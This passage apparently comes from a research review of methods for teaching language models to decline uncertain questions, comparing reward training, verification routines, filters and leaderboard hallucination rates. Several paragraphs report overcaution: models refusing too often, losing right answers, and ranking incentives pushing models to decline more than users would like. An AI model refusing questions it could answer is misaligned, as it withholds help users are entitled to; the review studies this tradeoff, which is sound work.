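Training improved calibration far more than the prompt did, but lowered accuracy by about one point. The prompt still helped after training, though it more than doubled the length of the replies on HotpotQA. Part of this benefit may come from familiarity, because the model had trained with that prompt.

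RLCR has a smaller advantage when confidence is used to choose which answers to release. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, while the token probabilities of the ordinary model's answers reached 0.72 without extra training. On the other six datasets, RLCR had the higher AUROC, at 0.68 compared with 0.60. Training a model to state its confidence may therefore be most useful when the questions differ from those the developer has labelled.

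Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on MATH. They trained an RLCR-style model and used code to withhold its answers when its stated confidence fell below the threshold for each penalty. At a penalty of 1, it performed about as well as Reinforced Hesitation. At a penalty of 10, it gave 42.7 right and 2.6 wrong answers per 100 problems, while the Reinforced Hesitation model trained for that penalty gave 62.9 right and 2.8 wrong. Almost the same number of answers passed thresholds of 67% and 83%, so the model rarely stated a confidence between them. Its confidences still bunched together after training, the same problem that limits thresholds on untrained models' confidence.

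The confidence model has the practical advantage that a developer can change its cutoff without retraining. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to give Reinforced Hesitation the same flexibility by training a single model on several penalties and stating the current one in the prompt. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, that model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

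### Training on written-out checks

*Do I Really Know?* describes VeriFY, a method that trains models to follow a routine much like Chain-of-Verification before they reply. VeriFY builds each training example in five steps.

1. The model answers a factual question.
2. A stronger model writes a related question that tests the answer, for example by rephrasing the original.
3. The model answers the new question without seeing its first answer.
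4. It answers the original question again, this time with the check question and its answer in view.
5. The stronger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and if not, with an abstention.

Many training examples contain false answers, which ordinary training would teach the model to repeat. VeriFY leaves those passages in the text but excludes them from the training objective, so the model learns how to react to a false answer without learning to write one.

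The researchers keep a training example only if the check passed a right answer or failed a wrong one. Because they discard examples in which a wrong answer passed, the model is never trained on the errors it makes consistently, which consistency checks also miss.

The paper compares VeriFY with a scaffold that samples several answers and declines to answer if they disagree. The table gives right and wrong answers per 100 TriviaQA questions, with Youden's J estimated from the changes in those totals. VeriFY's figures are for the version that excludes only the false answers from training.

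| Model | Untrained: right / wrong | Scaffold: right / wrong | VeriFY: right / wrong | J, scaffold | J, VeriFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.3 / 9.7 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 / 23.1 | 72.8 / 13.7 | 72.0 / 8.8 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 60.9 / 9.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.0 / 10.1 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

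Training with VeriFY worked better than the scaffold for both Gemma models. For Llama, the scaffold withheld far more right answers but also far more wrong ones, and it scores higher than VeriFY once a wrong answer loses more than about 2.1 points. The paper rates VeriFY higher in every case because it uses F1, which here gives more weight to keeping right answers than to removing the last few errors. VeriFY also had help from a stronger model, which wrote the check questions and judged agreement in its training data, while the paper suggests the scaffold may have needed a more capable judge.

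A model seems to need examples of its own uncertainty, because one model's gaps in knowledge don't reliably match another's. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on examples that Qwen2.5 7B had produced, Gemma declined only 1.5% of the questions.

*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed Arabic-focused platform from Qatar whose 27-billion-parameter model was trained on the same kind of five-step checks. The model scored 59.5 on the hallucination part of a safety test, compared with 58.3 for Google's chat model built on the same base. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of the checks.

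### Prompts, training and filters on one model

Terven and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using Qwen3-14B throughout. They started with a prompt that stated the abstention threshold, then tried three ways to improve on it. First, they trained the model with a reward that depended on the threshold. Second, they filtered the unchanged model's answers by P(True), corrected on labelled questions. Third, they trained a separate selector to judge the unchanged model's answers. The table shows the results per 100 questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

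| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | NQ-Open: right | NQ-Open: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 45.3 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 42.3 |
| Reward training | 21.5 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| P(True) filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

Compared with the prompt alone, the selector removed 87% of the errors on TriviaQA and kept 58% of the right answers. It did better than reward training on both counts and took about a third as much computing time per run. Reward training may have needed longer runs than these short ones, since its results varied widely from run to run. But for a developer with a small budget and a few thousand labelled questions, training a judge for the answers looks like a safer choice than retraining the model that writes them. None of the four methods did better than declining every question on NQ-Open, which neither the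 training nor the correction had covered.

Before penalty training, Mohamadi and colleagues told their medical model that a wrong answer would lose either 1 or 5 points. It declined 6.6% of the questions with the 1-point penalty and 5.9% with the 5-point penalty. The copies trained with those penalties declined 46% and 93%, respectively. Stating a penalty therefore had no useful effect on this small model until training applied it.

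### What public standings reveal about declining

These experiments used small or mid-sized open models. With commercial models, outsiders can usually measure only the result of the training. One such measure, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields. The main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for declining.

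On a version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that appears to predate Google's Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5 (with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback) ranks first, with an index of 43 and an accuracy of 65%. Claude Opus 5 is second, with an index of 37 and an accuracy of 61%. The very small MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

Gemini 3 Pro's figures show that the benchmark calculates its hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the model an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it scored 13 on the index, so it gave about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions. Dividing 41 by the 46 questions it didn't get right gives 89%, which matches the published rate apart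 from rounding.

The same arithmetic gives approximate results for other models, including the figures reported for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 63% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 24 | 15 | 62% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 39 | 4 | 90% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 41 | 5 | 88% | 43% |
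| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 33 | 24 | 58% | 43% |

Accuracy depends mostly on how much a model knows. The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it doesn't get right. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrong on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%. GPT-5.5 had both high accuracy and a hallucination rate of nearly 90% because it answered almost every question.

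The last column is the one to use when judging how far to trust an answer. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had very different hallucination rates, but about 43% of the answers each gave were wrong. Claude Fable 5 has a slightly higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5, yet it gives many more right answers and a third fewer wrong ones. It also declines less often, so its improvement comes from getting more questions right. Artificial Analysis has since revised the benchmark to version 1.1, so comparisons between older and newer models are approximate.

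The company's overall ranking now also gives some credit for declining to answer. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the ranking, and the non-hallucination rate makes up 5%. If the non-hallucination rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with Claude Fable 5's results would raise its score by declining any question on which it was less than about 92% sure. Developers who train for this ranking would have a strong reason to make their models more cautious, possibly more cautious than users would like.

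### Adding a scaffold to a trained model

A scaffold's prompt can improve the results of a model already trained to decline. Stating the scoring rule doubled Claude Opus 4.5's net score on SimpleQA, even though the model already declined many of the questions. A scaffold may help less when it detects uncertainty that already leads the model to decline, which would explain why comparing two answers caught a smaller share of Claude's errors than of GPT-5's.

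Models can also refuse too often. When GPT-5 mini was simply told it could say "I don't know", it gave fewer than half as many right answers on PopQA. *Do I Really Know?* tested models already trained to refuse questions they had once got wrong, inserting an unrelated question and answer before the real question. With Gemma 2 2B, the share of known answers that the model still gave fell from 79% to 57%. With the 9B version, it rose from 83% to 85%, but more of the answers were wrong. The paper concludes that models must learn to reason about uncertainty in training, but an irrelevant insertion is a poor substitute for a real check. A fairer test would have the untrained model follow VeriFY's five steps.

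A scaffold can also use a trained refusal as a signal to try again. Mohamadi and colleagues repeated a question whenever their penalty-1 model declined it, up to 64 attempts in total. On logic puzzles, this turned 19 abstentions per 100 questions into 15 right answers and 4 wrong ones. On MATH, they passed each declined problem from the most cautious model to less cautious ones. Stopping at the penalty-1 model gave 88.5 right and 6.9 wrong answers per 100 problems, barely different from using that model alone (87.6 and 6.3). They didn't report results for either method on the medical questions, where another attempt can't supply a fact the model never learned. Searching for the missing fact is a more promising response to a refusal in that case.

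To find out which effect a prompt has, a developer can run the trained model with and without it and require a best guess on each question the model declines only with the prompt. If those guesses are wrong much more often than the answers the model still gives, the prompt is helping the model decline questions it is more likely to get wrong. If they are wrong about equally often, the prompt is only making the model answer fewer questions.
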